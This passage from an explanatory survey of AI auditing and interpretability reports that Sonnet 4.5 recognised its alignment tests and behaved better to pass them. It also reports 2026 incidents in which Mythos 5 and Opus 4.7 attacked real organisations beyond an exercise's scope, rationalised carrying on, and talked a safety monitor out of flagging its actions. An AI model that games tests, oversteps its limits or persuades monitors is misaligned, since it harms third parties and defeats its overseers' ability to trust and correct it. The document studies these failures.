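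The objection also affects the comparison between internal tools and conversation. Intensive training on one subject should favour internal tools, which makes their modest results in AuditBench more discouraging. But such training can also favour tools that work from text. The best tool was asking a model to continue passages. It succeeded in more than 80% of investigations when the model had learned its behaviour from documents, which are also passages of text. Its overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% for models that had learned from conversations, so its large lead depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

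Szablewski and colleagues generally got their strongest results by comparing a model with its original, but they point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural equivalent to compare with. A developer usually keeps earlier versions, but comparing the model with one of them would show every change, including the intended improvements. An outside auditor might have only the finished model.

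## Incident investigations and release decisions at AI developers

Developers also have to audit models in which nobody has planted anything, and then decide whether to release them. In 2025, shortly before Anthropic released one such model, the company's researchers changed the model's activations and found that its test results had been misleading.

### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether the model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to do otherwise. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The score was therefore poor evidence of how the model would behave with real users.

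Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by weakening the model's internal signal that it was in a test. Researchers often find such a signal by averaging the activations over prompts that look like tests, doing the same for prompts that look like ordinary use, and subtracting one average from the other. This gives a direction v, and steering removes some of it from the activations h:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

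The number α sets how much of v to subtract from h. If h were just (5, 1) and v were (1, 0), an α of 3 would give (2, 1), which reduces the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

With the signal weakened, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. The true rate could be higher, because steering only partly solved the problem. It could also be lower, because pushing activations away from their normal values can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to tests. Researchers can check for such disruption by steering with random directions of the same size.

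The intervention used one direction in the model and did not require tracing a circuit. It did not show how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue that researchers should try simple methods first, because simple steering worked better here than more complex techniques.

Anthropic released the model anyway. The 8% figure helped the company judge how far to trust its tests, but the decision depended on the figure only if a higher one would have stopped the release. Anthropic is not known to have set such a limit.

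### Whether the models believed they were in a simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

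Investigators wanted to know whether the models believed the systems they attacked were simulated. If so, properly isolating the exercises would solve much of the problem. If the models had good reason to know the systems were real, their training was also flawed.

Anthropic at first accepted the innocent explanation, because the models' written reasoning regularly called the internet a simulation. In September it published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which it said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The study found that the models were reckless in pursuing their task and that their reasoning was biased, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

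The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Most of the evidence about it came from text:

| Method | What investigators did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Counted how often the model clearly took new evidence as a sign of the real internet | 1% of actions |
| Showing evidence out of context | Gave the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems |
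| Asking questions mid-run | Asked whether its actions might do real harm, sometimes describing the answer as private | It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, or 27% when the answer was "private" |
| Replaying edited transcripts | Added signs that the target was real just before a key decision | Mentions that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time |

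Investigators then used two tools to compare the model's statements with its activations. The natural language autoencoder turns a list of activations into a written description. The template lens measures how closely the activations at a token resemble the average activations that come before a given word, such as "perhaps".

When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the template lens showed raised signals for words expressing uncertainty at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model had not written any such words there. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the written description indicated that the environment was real.

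Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive" of a gap between what the model wrote and its internal state. That seems right, since the first difference is small. The second figure has no comparison, so it is hard to know how often the tool would produce the word "real" in an exercise that was in fact simulated. A description that calls a web page real might only mean that the page had loaded properly.

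The tool also produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" for 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless. Anthropic points out that these descriptions could be read innocently, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

Investigators did look for a comparison in a second model, an unreleased research system. They asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on with its task anyway, and 10 of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalisation. Investigators found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. However, at most 15 of the "no" answers to this question can have ended that way. At a rate of 10 in 210, fewer than one of those 15 would be expected to show the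 sign, so its absence is weak evidence of a difference between the two groups.

Investigators trusted Mythos 5's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. They did so even though the investigation was about whether those statements were reliable. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

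The edited replays are arguably better evidence, because they don't depend on the model's account of itself or on anyone's reading of its activations. They intervene, in Woodward's sense, on the text instead of the neurons. Hints that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote without clearly changing what it did. Telling it outright that the host was live and not a replica stopped it from using its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated alternative.

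A reminder of which systems were within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the decision, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also contributed to the biased reasoning.

Replays also distinguished Mythos 5 from Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, with most of the remaining actions limited to reading, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Investigators could therefore establish that this model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it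 had permission, without examining individual neurons.

A unit-level trace would have been hard to use for these questions, because an attribution graph explains the model's choice of one token, while the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. Someone would first have had to choose which tokens to trace. The replays could have helped with that choice by showing where a change in the evidence altered the outcome.

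### What Anthropic changed

When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model. It now concedes that its audits gave no warning of anything as severe as the incidents. Because of the investigation, it has added tests to its pre-release assessment that recreate the conditions of the incidents, including an exercise that can't be solved within its stated limits.

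Anthropic also looked for a cause in the training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Only the first was trained on a few tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting failure. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

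Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of such tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model scored 4.1. This is good evidence that the training helps, but Anthropic says it still has no definitive root cause and cannot fully explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models.

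The AI monitor that reviews Anthropic's records for dangerous behaviour flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. When investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic is now working to make it harder to persuade.

Evidence from behaviour, training experiments or tests of the monitor supports each of these decisions, and Anthropic attributes none of them to the activations alone. The internal evidence was therefore not clearly actionable in Orgad and colleagues' sense, but it gave the investigators another reason to doubt the model's account of itself, which had misled them in July.

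### A second incident and an outside investigation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI's researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

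AISI (2026) investigated its own security and also the model's alignment, on the grounds that people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with simulated copies of the original test, which examined the model's actions, its reasoning and its answers to questions. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Results were similar, though less marked, in models from other companies.

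Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated. Testers who followed this advice would not have to determine what the model believed before taking its behaviour seriously.

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being tested.

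The answer affects how reassured to be by results such as those from Anthropic's simulation of its earlier incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Steering like that used on Sonnet 4.5 might help settle the dispute, but it could make models behave better or worse. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. In the simulated incidents, models did harm when they concluded that nothing was real, so weakening that conclusion might make them more careful. A single direction for "this is a test" might combine two ideas with opposite effects, that someone is watching and that no one can get hurt.

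AISI's work is unusual because it comes from outside the developer. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation of the earlier incidents. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its reading of the model's words, but repeating the analysis of the activations requires the model's weights, which are not public. Most of the internal evidence in these cases therefore comes from the company that built and sells the models and also investigated them. Even the account of Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Google DeepMind, a competitor, relies on Anthropic's figures. Anthropic has been willing to publish findings that embarrass it, which counts in its favour, but outsiders still can't tell what a different analyst would have found in the same activations.

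### Reasoning that models do not write down

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's cards now regularly include evidence from the model's internals. One published in April 2026, for example, has a separate section on white-box analysis, which means examining a model's internals as well as its outputs.

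Such analysis has become more important because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports this finding, which appears in the November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has similarly reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

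Investigators of the 2026 incidents relied most on the models' written reasoning. If future models write down less of their thinking, that reasoning will be less informative, and investigators may have to rely on activations, which are harder to interpret. Weak evidence from activations is more useful when there is little other evidence, but it is no more accurate, so developers would need to measure how often their tools raise false alarms before acting on them.

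### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on a proxy task, which is a smaller problem with a clear result. They use complicated methods only if simple ones fail.

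The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged new designs by how accurately they reproduced activations with few features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it learned little from these comparisons, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would allow people to do. It learned more from practical tests. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. Attempts to make models forget knowledge also gave poor results.

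The team says interpretability has had some useful applications to safety, but that these came from very incomplete understanding. It thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach, though it doesn't rule it out or ask everyone to stop trying. According to Wiblin's summary of a podcast interview, Nanda, who leads the team, says that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

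Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has given more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also studying models at several levels of abstraction, as Vilas and colleagues had urged.

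Lindsey argues largely from events, saying that written reasoning may become less reliable and that recent incidents have created a need for investigations whose results the public can follow. Such investigations often need to establish what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision. The edited replays worked quite well for the second question. The first is harder, and the evidence from activations was too weak to answer it for Mythos 5.

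### The dispute over the ambitious programme

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had criticised the ambitious programme earlier in 2025, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large networks, like the weather or a brain, are complex systems, which seldom reduce to a few simple mechanisms. An explanation that a person can grasp would have to compress a vast file of weights into something extremely short, which may be impossible without losing what matters. They also think years of effort have produced little of practical use.

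They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that represent a concept such as honesty, and learning to detect and control those patterns. A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* links to their article and calls DeepMind's change of course "entirely foreseeable".

The argument from complexity is weaker against explaining a single decision than against explaining a whole model. Hendrycks and Hiscott also propose looking inside the model, not only testing its behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 case is a good example of the approach they prefer, because researchers learned something important by changing one broad pattern, without finding a circuit.

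Supporters of the ambitious programme can reply that partial, pragmatic methods find only what someone has thought to look for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that many risks from AI result from its opacity, because people who don't understand a model's mechanisms can't predict harmful behaviour well or rule it out. Ruling it out is the hardest of these tasks for pragmatic methods. A detector for one kind of deception may catch that kind, but a negative result is little evidence about other kinds.

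*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection. It argues that the pragmatic approach compares interpretability methods with methods that need fewer resources and don't look inside the model, so researchers will keep whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay criticises natural language autoencoders in particular, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the description may be invented. These weaknesses partly explain why the evidence about Mythos 5 remained inconclusive.

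Newer evidence also supports the ambitious programme. DeepMind's team based its judgement partly on the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders. Almost a year later, Cammarata, and Shone and Dunlap, reported that most neurons in large language models are readable. That would remove one obstacle to a full explanation, but the number of parts would still be another.

One commenter on DeepMind's post complained that much of AI safety research no longer aims at a solution, only at small reductions in risk. Another replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from work of that kind. The disagreement is partly about time. A research programme that needs decades is unlikely to help in time if powerful systems arrive in a few years, but incidents like those of 2026 would be easier to investigate if earlier researchers had worked out more of the basics.

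In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Most of them work at universities, so their survey depends less on the developers' view. They see a need for internal methods, because tests and training based on behaviour can fail against a model that deceives people. But they think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle the failures that behavioural methods miss, and they list as an open problem the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary.

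They also describe ways the research could make things worse. A partial or mistaken explanation may make people overconfident, safeguards may fail once a model is in use, attackers may exploit the findings, and the work may take resources from other safety research. They conclude that mechanistic interpretability should be one method among many, used alongside tests of behaviour.
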